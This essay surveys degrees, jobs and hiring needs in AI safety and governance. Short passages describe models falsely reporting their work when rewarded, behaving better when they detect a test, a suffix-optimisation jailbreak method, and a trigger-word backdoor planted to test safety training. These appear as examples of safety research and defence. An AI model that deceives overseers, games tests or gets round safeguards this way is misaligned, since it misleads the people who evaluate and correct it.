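# University degrees and PhDs in machine learning as preparation for AI safety and governance work

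## University degrees and the jobs they lead to in AI safety and governance

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that guide how people build and use those systems. Both fields are young, and few universities offer degrees in them. People usually enter technical jobs from computer science, mathematics or physics, and governance jobs from law, economics or public policy. Current AI systems use machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. A machine learning degree is therefore an obvious preparation for safety research, though how useful it is depends heavily on the job.

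### What the work consists of

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides safety research into three kinds: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the same division. Four terms recur across these categories. Alignment means trying to make a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, robustness means a system keeps behaving well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and evaluation is systematic testing.

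One task in AI safety research is testing a model for deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. To catch a model inducing a false belief, a researcher needs a case where the truth is on record. She might give the model a coding job that cannot succeed and compare its final report with the log of what it did. One false report could be an ordinary mistake, so she runs the job hundreds of times with small changes to see whether false reports are systematic, and varies the reward for success to see whether they serve a goal. If false reports are common when success is rewarded and rare when it isn't, simple error becomes a less likely explanation. Even then, the model might have recognised the test and would act differently in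 real use.

One governance task is drafting a rule that requires companies to report incidents. The same glossary describes incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases where an AI system failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. A law must also specify whether the report comes from the company that trained the model or the one that built a product on it, how many days that company has, which office receives the report, and what the penalty is for not reporting. The phrase "potentially harmful" is also hard to apply. A broad reading would flood the office with trivial reports, while a narrow one would let a company argue that a failure inside its own test environment was never going to hurt anyone. The drafter needs to know what a developer can learn from its logs three days after an incident, but doesn't need to be able to train a model.

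### The jobs and who offers them

The fullest public descriptions of these jobs come from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. It recommends careers in both AI safety and governance, so its guides are partly advocacy. Its guide *AI safety technical research* separates empirical work, or experiments on existing models, from theoretical work, which is mostly mathematics about how future systems might behave. There are fewer jobs in theoretical work.

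A research engineer writes the code and runs the experiments for a research agenda, usually one that other people set. A research scientist designs studies, interprets the results and writes them up, and has more say over which experiment comes next. A research lead sets the agenda and supervises others. According to 80,000 Hours, research leads do less programming and need more theoretical understanding and research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and decide when to drop them. The vast majority of research leads have PhDs.

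Job titles are a poor guide to these differences, and an applicant learns more by asking who chooses the research questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, advertised one post on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board as *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Model Transparency*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also combined the two titles in a listing on that board, for a post that pays $140,000 to $200,000 and involves both leading research and running large experiments.

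In AI governance, policy analysts study what governments or companies could do about AI and write for the people who decide. This work includes designing specific policies, studying whether they could pass and be enforced, and forecasting what AI will be able to do, according to 80,000 Hours' guide *AI policy and strategy research*. The guide's main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank whose researchers began work on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and later testified to Congress on the subject. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that much governance research may prove useless, and that even when a policy passes, it is hard to tell whether any piece of research made the difference.

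Government advisers work closer to the decision. In the US Congress, some advisers serve one member and handle whatever that office deals with, while others serve a committee and write more of the bills. In the executive agencies, political appointees change with the president, while career civil servants stay. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation, which includes drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, which excludes many foreign students at American universities, whatever they studied.

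Technical governance lies between the two sides and includes work on chip controls, security standards or evaluation methods for use in policy. The main requirement is a quantitative background, but 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* adds that explaining technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier.

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire for both safety and governance. So do some nonprofits and the government bodies that evaluate models, including the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Think tanks mostly hire analysts. Universities employ researchers of every kind, though a professorship requires a PhD.

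### Bachelor's, master's and PhD

A bachelor's degree is the first university degree and teaches the foundations of a subject. A master's degree goes deeper into that subject or lets a graduate move to another. A PhD trains someone to do original research. The names are the same nearly everywhere, but the usual lengths and entry rules differ by country.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Continental Europe |
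|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 4 years, with general courses beside the main subject | 3 years (4 in Scotland), mostly one subject | Usually 3 years, in some countries 4 |
| Master's | 1 to 2 years | Usually 1 year | Usually 2 years |
| PhD | Often 5 to 6 years; many enter straight from a bachelor's and begin with courses and exams | 3 to 4 years, with research from early on; many enter after a master's | 3 to 5 years, normally after a master's; often a salaried university job |

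An American PhD takes much longer than a British one partly because it includes master's-level teaching. Counting from the start of university, the American route takes nine or ten years, the English one seven or eight, and the continental European one eight to ten.

American students can also choose to study AI as a major (the main subject of a bachelor's degree), a minor (a smaller second subject) or a concentration (a set of related courses within a major). *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) listed 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations or specialisations in early 2026, but covered only those offered by computer science departments.

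Master's degrees vary in length and purpose. Some are taught degrees, which consist mainly of courses, and others are research degrees, which consist mainly of a project. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to do a PhD, because most master's degrees in machine learning mainly prepare students for industry, according to 80,000 Hours.

A thesis is a long document presenting a student's own research. Americans usually call the doctoral one a dissertation. A master's thesis takes some months and may do no more than extend known results. A PhD thesis has to add something new, and examiners question the student about it before the university awards the degree. In machine learning, a PhD thesis often consists of several conference papers with an introduction and a conclusion.

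The supervisor, or advisor in the United States, is the academic who guides a PhD student's research. The University of York tells applicants to its PhD in Safe AI that the supervisor will monitor their progress and help them refine the focus of their research. 80,000 Hours says that a student's quality of life and how much they learn both depend on the supervisor, and that applicants find it hard to judge one in advance. It advises applicants to ask the supervisor's current and former students frank questions.

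### AI ethics and AI safety as course subjects

A course catalogue may list both AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with the harm AI does to people now and the values at stake: unfair decisions, privacy, accountability and working conditions. AI safety deals with systems that fail to behave as people intend, and with dangers that grow as systems become more capable. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes the two by what students learn to do: safety education teaches people to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations and propose remedies, while ethics focuses on values, norms and consequences for society.

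*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that the two fields share several problems. One is a shift in the data, as when a hospital uses a model trained on patients from another city. A safety lecturer will want to know how far the model's accuracy falls and whether anyone could have detected the fall beforehand, while an ethics lecturer will want to know which patients bear the errors and how they can contest a decision. Other shared problems include opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and the learning of human values. Some methods are largely confined to one field. Only the ethics papers discussed involving affected people in the design of a system, and most work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks was in the safety papers.

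*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Critics of safety research say that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Critics of ethics research reply that a call for justice gives engineers little guidance on what to change in a model. The first complaint is about priorities and the second is about how specific the advice is, so neither shows that a student of one subject should skip the other.

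The headline numbers make the depth of the division look more certain than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the papers as not engaging substantially with the other field. They used a language model to sort the papers, and its initial agreement with the two researchers was only moderate, so the counts in the small remaining categories are rough. Roytburg and Miller, who worked from conference papers, found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. But they assigned authors to camps by keywords. By the same measure, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both camps' vocabularies, so the authors are less clearly divided than the papers.

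Universities have drawn the line between AI safety and AI ethics in different places. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) covered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, fairness, legal liability, unemployment and autonomous weapons in one semester. Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment*, a seminar whose reading list runs to 2023, left out fairness because other Princeton courses covered it. That division is sensible where the other courses exist and students take them. But a graduate may have "ethics of AI" on a transcript without ever having tested a model, or "AI safety" without having thought about who can appeal against a model's decisions.

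### How safety entered universities

In the mid-2010s, only a few research groups worked on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, turned philosophers' concerns into a technical research agenda. That August, the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote what Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, called the standard textbook for AI students. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the center $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy (2016) reasoned in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* that an academic center would help establish safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

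The field was still small in 2018. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) described the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as an "emerging field". Columbia taught its course that spring and warned computer science students to expect a lot of reading, writing and discussion.

Dedicated doctoral training followed in Britain. In 2019 King's College London announced a joint centre with Imperial College for PhD students in safe and trusted AI (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*). In December 2023 the University of York opened applications for another, which it described as the first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme in the UK to focus solely on AI safety (*Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI*). Its official theme is the safety assurance of autonomous systems, a concern whose roots in engineering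 predate the worry about superintelligence. Stanford University similarly lists robot autonomy and feedback control among its AI safety courses. Because "safety" in a title can refer to this kind of engineering, a student who wants to study deception in language models would need to check what a programme covers.

The number of for-credit courses on advanced AI then grew quickly. Harvard's first, *AI Safety* (2025), was a graduate course that required probability, proofs and basic machine learning. In autumn 2026 the University of Toronto offered up to 60 places on the Fields Institute's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), and pointed students to lecture notes from similar courses at Cornell and Harvard. Some career advice is now out of date. 80,000 Hours still tells readers of its guide to technical careers that university courses in the subject probably do not exist yet.

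The new master's degrees lean towards ethics and governance. Cambridge launched a part-time degree in the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the University of Leeds scheduled one in AI ethics and society for September 2026. Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree* describes Imperial's new degree as combining technical AI training with economics, law and governance. Oxford will follow with a twelve-month course in law, governance and AI. The University of Oxford's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc* gives 2027–28 as the expected year of first entry.

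## What employers in AI safety and governance look for

Employers seldom publish who applied for a post, who got it and why, so outsiders depend on job adverts and interviews with the people who hire. The most detailed recent interviews come from MATS, which runs a research fellowship (a paid, mentored research programme lasting weeks or months, outside any degree). In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman wrote up his impressions and mostly did not count answers, so a finding may reflect the views of nearly all 23 people or only a few.

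### Too few people to supervise beginners

Teichman's main finding was that AI safety organisations have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. More funding does not solve this quickly. For example, a nonprofit with two senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors properly, has room for only six juniors even if a donor offers to pay for ten. One poor hire takes up a sixth of that room. Managers therefore look for people who can contribute at once with little guidance, usually experienced researchers. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

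Fear of a bad hire also affects which evidence managers trust. According to MATS, they learn most from having worked with a candidate or from a strong endorsement by a colleague they respect, and less from degrees, interviews or even publications. An ordinary academic reference counts for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A useful reference comes from someone whom safety employers know and who has supervised enough researchers to compare the candidate with others. Employers can therefore value two degrees with the same title very differently, depending on who supervised the thesis.

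It also describes fellowships as playing a large part in hiring, because a mentor watches a fellow work for months. MATS, which runs a fellowship, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its interviewees also criticised fellowships. Several organisations thought three months was too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week trial used purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

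*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters inside it. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager at another regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified straight away, yet posts in the field stayed empty for months. Five people on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values that in practice measured familiarity with the AI safety community: which events they had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. One recruiter had to screen people for "taste", which nobody had defined.

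On this account, employers create part of the shortage by worrying much more about a bad hire than about an unfilled job. The interviewees were not a neutral sample, since most of the applicants came forward after an earlier article on the same theme, and many had backgrounds in operations, policy, law or communications rather than research. One organisation had also found that people with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, which gives managers some reason to distrust qualifications on paper. Both explanations can be true, because supervisors can be scarce while employers are also poor at spotting the applicants who would need little supervision. Neither set of interviews followed rejected candidates to see how they did elsewhere, which would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

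### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In a similar MATS study from the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours and sorted safety researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next experiment. A Connector links theory to experiment and may start a new line of research. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at managing people and projects, or at communicating. On a project about models that give false reports, a Connector might suggest why training rewards them, and an Iterator might test twenty versions of that idea in a week. An Amplifier would keep the project on schedule and make sure the result reached the people who could use it.

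In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies needed them to work through a backlog of experiments. Small nonprofits had usually formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second Connector, but they badly needed Amplifiers once they approached 20 employees. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small nonprofits did. They particularly valued research that connected today's language models to older ideas in AI, whereas companies cared about the models themselves. Students who learn what impresses a university department may therefore be learning something that other employers want less.

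In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would take over more of the routine work of running experiments. The study's author added in a comment that AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of the two types, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Demand for Amplifiers had also grown. About 18 months after the 2024 study, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that they were the easiest remaining gain for anyone trying to build up the field.

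The two studies are roughly comparable at best, since the later one was smaller and added governance jobs, and both report opinions. Their forecasts are particularly weak evidence because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about what the field would need next and, according to the 2025 study, MATS had not formally assessed how the earlier findings held up.

### What AI does to junior jobs

Some teams at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, now build entire software features for them. Interviewees thought experienced engineers gained far more from agents than beginners did. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed something badly and tells it what to fix, while a junior engineer more often accepts the code as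 written, and colleagues later have to rewrite it.

Organisations therefore expected to need fewer people within two to five years for junior technical work, meaning carrying out somebody else's plan. They expected to need more people who can choose good questions, direct AI systems, check the output and deal with other people. These are managers' impressions, and MATS did not measure how seniors and juniors perform with the same tools. But hiring has already moved in the direction they predicted. In an advert for its Model Transparency team that closed in June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute required both engineers and scientists to know how to build and supervise AI agents while verifying the quality of the agents' work.

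Engineers have traditionally learned to recognise bad code by writing some, watching it break and having a senior colleague explain why. Much of that happened in the junior jobs that employers expect to cut. A degree that lets students hand every exercise to an agent would leave them without the judgment that employers want, but banning agents would leave out a skill that the AI Security Institute already lists as a requirement.

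### What candidates lack

MATS heard that technical candidates needed deeper machine learning training and more practice with large production codebases. They also needed to match the quality of their code to how long it has to last, since a script for one afternoon's experiment can be much rougher than a tool that five teams will use for two years. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach.

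Frontier companies also separate safety research from the work of putting it into practice. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably. An engineer then has to build that method into a released model without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS's interviewees said that nobody can study this engineering work outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. A new graduate has a better chance at the research jobs, especially with a specialism such as evaluating language models.

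Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs did not know how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and what powers a regulator has. Interviewees thought candidates could learn only part of this by reading. The rest, such as when to raise a proposal and how to work with people who oppose it, comes from working in government, so they valued a placement in a congressional office or an agency far above a policy project done alone. They also wanted people who could accept a partial win and keep working.

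There is much less evidence on governance. MATS held fewer interviews in that area, and few others have studied it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of publications on hiring, found almost no public information about the current needs of governance organisations. The most comprehensive post on the subject dated from 2023. The review's author, who had been in the field for four months, also warned that most of its sections relied heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd, so a claim that appears in several places may reflect only one organisation's view.

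80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations. Several said that someone who is talented, or has one to three years of experience in a relevant skill, may need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI to get hired. That advice explicitly excludes technical research roles, which need much more preparation. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. The respondents also urged people to publish their work, since employers want evidence that a person can do the job. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. 80,000 Hours published these results in a newsletter without saying how many of the 38 supported each one.

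BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports, as MATS does, that employers want people who can lead work without much supervision. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They accepted a strong record from outside AI safety, either years of work or a few impressive projects, as long as the person had thought seriously about AI risk and could explain why it mattered to them. BlueDot's sample research lead is a recognised expert who has taken research from the first question to publication, and its sample policy lead has worked directly with government. BlueDot assembled these profiles from several conversations, so they illustrate what managers want rather than set a minimum standard.

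The post ends by recruiting for BlueDot's own free 30-hour course, which BlueDot says employers see as a strong signal of motivation. The 80,000 Hours respondents mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other programme, which gives the claim some independent support. But being motivated doesn't make someone competent, and 30 hours is not enough to teach them to run experiments.

All three organisations have a stake in the answers. MATS and BlueDot run training programmes, and 80,000 Hours recommends such programmes and runs a job board. None of them would gain much from finding that an ordinary degree is enough. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in a field this small they may have spoken to many of the same managers. The shortage of supervisors is the most believable finding, since an organisation that trains junior researchers has little reason to falsely claim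 that they struggle to find work.

### A skills list for judging degrees

Together, the interviews and job adverts suggest that employers look for seven skills. No employer has published them as a single standard, and few jobs call for all seven.

1. Machine learning and mathematics: knowing how models learn, and enough statistics to tell a real effect from luck. Suppose a new training method cuts a model's false reports from 24 in 200 trials to 18 in 200. The difference is 3 percentage points and its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is also about 3 points, so the improvement could easily be luck.
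2. Software engineering in large codebases: changing a big program that other people depend on. A typical task is to add a safety check to a company's training software while several other teams are editing it. yams and colleagues heard that many developers would drown in code on that scale.
3. Fast experimentation: getting from a question to a rough answer in hours or days. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advert, includes building tools to measure quickly how well new jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
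4. Research taste: judging which questions are worth the time. A method for detecting deception might work on a small model and fail on a larger one, and someone has to decide whether it deserves another month.
5. Knowledge of safety problems: knowing how AI systems fail and which methods researchers have already tried. At the AI Security Institute, staff may review a developer's argument that a model is safe to release. They need to know, for example, that a model can behave better when it detects a test.
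6. Explaining technical matters to non-experts: telling a minister's office in two pages what a test result means, and what it would be wrong to conclude from it.
7. Knowledge of how government works: judging, for instance, whether an existing agency could require incident reports or whether that would take a new law. At a junior level, George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate*, a post supporting the AI programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), involves helping to sort through public comments on draft documents.

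A research engineer relies most on the first three skills, and a research lead also needs taste and a wide knowledge of safety problems. A policy analyst needs much less programming but does need the last two. The list leaves out the patience and tact that MATS's governance interviewees stressed, because a course catalogue gives no way to judge them. It also leaves out information security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, so a cybersecurity student may be more employable than the list suggests.

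### Which degrees the adverts require

Job adverts cover less than interviews but are more exact, because employers have to state who may apply. Besides those from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, useful examples come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. For governance, *Frontier AI Research Lead* describes a senior post at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank.

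| Employer and post | Degree required or accepted | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer or scientist | Bachelor's in a related field, or equivalent experience | Significant software, machine learning or research engineering listed as a sign of good fit, not a strict requirement |
| AI Security Institute, model transparency research engineer or scientist | None named | A record of relevant, high-quality work, which may include blog posts |
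| CAISI, AI research scientist | None; education cannot count towards qualifying | At least one year of specialised experience, with peer-reviewed publications |
| METR, member of technical staff | None named | Carrying out advanced machine learning research; leading large software projects |
| CSET, frontier AI research lead | Master's, PhD or JD (the American law degree) in a relevant field | At least three years of research and policy analysis for the lower of two grades |

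None of the four technical employers requires a PhD for these posts. Anthropic lists formal education credentials among the things candidates don't need, but in the same advert it requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Of the five employers, only the think tank requires a graduate degree.

The qualifications for an American government post can depend heavily on how the job is classified. CAISI's research scientist post is classed as information technology, so applicants qualify on experience alone. Another CAISI post, on the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks, is classed as computer scientist and requires a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a bachelor's that includes 30 semester hours (about ten courses) of mathematics, statistics and computing. NIST applied the same rule in August 2026 to a post leading its work on AI standards. A philosophy graduate who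 had taught herself machine learning and published good research could therefore qualify as a CAISI research scientist but be ineligible for the cyberattack post. American students who want to keep government jobs open can avoid this problem by taking enough quantitative courses, whatever their main subject.

Think tanks differ in how much experience they accept in place of a graduate degree. CSET's *Research Fellow Applications* asks for either a graduate degree or at least five years of relevant work, while its *Data Research Analyst* requires a bachelor's degree and three to five years of work. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) is open to people with a PhD, a master's and three years of experience, or a bachelor's and still more experience. Some government jobs are stricter and accept only a particular degree, such as one in law or public policy, according to *Talent Constraints in AI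 Safety*.

A job advert states the minimum needed to apply, and the person hired may have far more. CAISI ignores education but wants peer-reviewed publications, which PhD students have much more time and help to produce than undergraduates do. A PhD may therefore be worth doing even when an advert doesn't require one. The AI Security Institute also accepts other kinds of public work and names training in a programme such as MATS as a useful sign. METR's advert for an engineer to run its cloud computing mentions no degree, but it requires eight years of professional experience, which rules out almost every new graduate.

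## What bachelor's and master's degrees in AI and machine learning teach

American universities may require their AI majors to take anywhere from the equivalent of one AI course to fourteen. Graduates at both ends of this range could truthfully tell Anthropic that they have a bachelor's degree in a related field. Students choosing between programmes and employers reading CVs therefore have to look at which courses a degree includes.

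### AI majors, minors and concentrations

*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, by a team at Northeastern University, is the best count of American programmes. The team used search engines and a language model to find programmes on the websites of 569 institutions, which together produced 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. About a third of the resulting links were wrong, so people corrected them and then checked every programme's label. Of the 73 AI majors they found, 66 had complete public requirements in April 2026. To compare these, the team rescaled each degree to 120 credits, the usual total for an American bachelor's degree. A typical course is worth three credits.

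| Part of the degree | Average credits | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the major requires | 65.5 | 36 | 106.7 |
| Required AI courses | 18.1 | 3 | 42 |
| AI electives | 9.9 | 0 | 27 |
| Required computer science, excluding AI | 19.3 | 3 | 39 |

A programme that requires few AI courses often lets students choose most of their AI courses from a list, or leans towards data science and statistics. Graduates may know one branch of AI very well, but an employer can't tell which one from the name of the degree.

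A general AI course is the most common requirement, at 92 percent of the 66 majors, and the few majors without one all require machine learning. Overall, 77 percent require a machine learning course, 37.9 percent require AI ethics, and slightly more than a third require deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models. Only 17 majors require general AI, machine learning and deep learning. Some machine learning courses include a few weeks of deep learning, so some students whose majors don't require a deep learning course will still have studied it, but a student who wants to do safety research can't assume that an AI major includes a full course.

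Minors require much less. The average AI minor has 19.1 credits, of which only 6.4, or about two courses, are in required AI courses. Of the 87 minors with complete requirements, 59 have one compulsory course and four have none. General AI is compulsory in 78.2 percent and AI ethics in 24.1 percent, and no minor requires both general AI and machine learning. Some minors are also harder to finish than they look because their listed requirements leave out prerequisites. A minor may still be enough for a law or economics student heading for governance work to follow a technical argument. But the US government post on AI cyberattacks requires 30 semester hours from applicants without a computer science degree, and an average minor alone would leave her about 11 hours short.

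Concentrations were the most common type of AI programme. The researchers suggest this is because departments can create one inside an existing degree, whereas a new degree needs several stages of approval that can take one to two years. They didn't test this explanation, and the number of AI majors still rose from 62 at the end of January 2026 to 73 in April. Carnegie Mellon University introduced the first American bachelor's degree in AI in 2018, and by 2022, 440 Chinese universities offered one. *Undergraduate University AI Education* (Pitas, Sotireli and colleagues, 2024) says the United States started slowly partly because many leading universities prefer to train general computer scientists and let them specialise in AI later.

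### The minimum for a computer science degree

Many future safety researchers will take an ordinary computer science degree, which may include very little AI. About once a decade, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society recommend what such a degree should contain. Their latest guideline, CS2023, sets out a core, which ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines as the topics every computer science graduate must know. AI takes up 12 of the core's 270 classroom hours, or 4.4 percent, which is about four weeks of a course that meets for three hours a week.

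Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* gives the figure as 16 hours because it includes four that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. It counts five hours for search (finding a sequence of steps that leads to a solution) and four for machine learning. The previous guideline, from 2013, had no AI in its equivalent of the core.

For students who study AI in more depth, CS2023 recommends another 18 hours. Even in this material, the guideline's AI chapter, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, marks the two main kinds of deep network "intuition only, no mathematics" and includes an overview of reinforcement learning. Experimental design, interpretability and attention (the central mechanism in modern language models) are optional, so a graduate could satisfy the guideline without ever examining how a model works internally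 or designing an experiment on one.

ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records one reader's objection that a late draft of the curriculum guideline was "very archaic". The reader, who had taught for a decade and worked on AI in industry, thought a student who followed it couldn't get an AI job or a PhD place, and wanted statistics and experimental design in a core course. The committee replied that the core was a minimum and that anyone planning a career in AI would take electives. This is reasonable, because the guideline also has to work for small colleges, but the committee in effect conceded the reader's main point, since a student who takes only the minimum isn't ready for AI research.

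The guideline's influence is unclear. Eaton and Epstein write that the series heavily influences degree requirements worldwide, but the Northeastern researchers found no documented case of a university applying it in full. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 survey in which 60 percent of the large American computing departments that replied did not require an AI course for their general computing degree. Only 56 of 149 departments replied, and some that require no AI course may spread the AI hours over courses with different names, as Eaton and Epstein recommend. A computer science student can still expect to learn most of her AI in electives.

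### What educators want to add

Cowit and colleagues also held 32 online discussions with 202 people involved in AI education for the Level Up AI project. The participants wanted every computing student to learn some history of AI, its older methods of logic and search, the basic ideas of machine learning, and its main applications, along with ethics and ordinary programming. For an AI major, they wanted much more mathematics and thorough coverage of deep learning. They also widely supported a capstone, a final project in which students define a problem, gather data, build a solution and evaluate it.

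They disagreed about how to teach mathematics. Some wanted traditional courses in linear algebra, calculus and probability at the start of the degree. Others feared that putting the hardest theory first would discourage promising students from starting or finishing the major, and preferred a single "Math for AI" course in which students compute results with software and skip most of the proofs. An applied course may well be enough for a research engineer. It is riskier for someone who wants to do theoretical safety research, or to apply to a mathematically demanding master's degree whose admissions office may not accept it in place of the usual courses.

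Some participants opposed AI majors altogether. They worried that graduates would know a little of everything, that employers preferred strong computer scientists, and that a degree designed around language models could look dated within ten years. Supporters argued that the country needed thousands of AI specialists. One dean said the university had resisted AI programmes until it enrolled a hundred fewer computer science freshmen. A new AI major may therefore owe as much to falling enrolment as to careful curriculum design, which is another reason to read its course list.

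Many participants favoured banning AI coding tools in the first programming courses, then having students in advanced courses use the tools and criticise, test and debug the output. This order would suit safety employers who want people who can both supervise AI agents and recognise bad code. Fast experimentation is harder to teach, because researchers usually get priority in using a university's specialised chips, and participants described student projects that used up a class's whole allowance of paid model use in a weekend.

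All the participants were committed to expanding AI education, so the discussions probably under-represent colleagues who think there is enough already. The researchers used a language model to write the first summaries of the transcripts. They checked samples, and one researcher read every transcript, but they acknowledge they can't rule out invented details.

### How safety researchers use the core subjects

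*Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (Kahani and Jaskolka, 2026) describes vectors and matrices as the basic mathematical tools of deep learning, and gradient descent as the main technique for training a model. Safety researchers use the same mathematics to find out what a trained model is doing and how it fails.

Linear algebra is useful in interpretability because a language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A researcher who wants to detect false statements can record the model's vectors while it makes true statements and while it makes false ones, then average each group. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, the averages might be (1, 3) for true statements and (4, −1) for false ones. Subtracting the true average from the false one gives the direction (3, −4). To score a new statement, she multiplies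 each number in its vector by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The true average scores −9 and the false average scores 16. A new statement with the vector (3, 0) scores 9, which is closer to the false average's score. If the two groups also differ in topic, the direction may track topic instead of truth, and the detector will then mislead her.

Probability courses teach a student to work out how much a clean test result shows. If a model gives no false reports in 300 independent trials, she can rule out true rates above 1 percent by the usual statistical standard, but not lower rates. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 trials about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Over a million similar jobs, a rate just below 1 percent would mean nearly 10,000 false reports.

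Optimisation is the search for the values that make a quantity as large or as small as possible. In training, gradient descent calculates which small change to each of the model's internal settings would reduce its errors, makes those changes and repeats. Robustness researchers can run a similar search on the prompt while keeping the model fixed. They add random characters to the end of a dangerous request, calculate which replacements would make the model more likely to comply, keep the best one and repeat. If this produces a working jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse similar prompts.

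A course in deep learning teaches how networks with many layers learn and how further training changes them. A researcher can use this knowledge to test whether safety training removes a hidden unwanted behavior. She first trains a small model to give false reports whenever a prompt contains a certain word. She then puts the model through ordinary safety training and checks whether the word still triggers false reports. She can tell whether the safety training worked because she knows what behavior to look for, which she wouldn't if the model had picked it up unnoticed.

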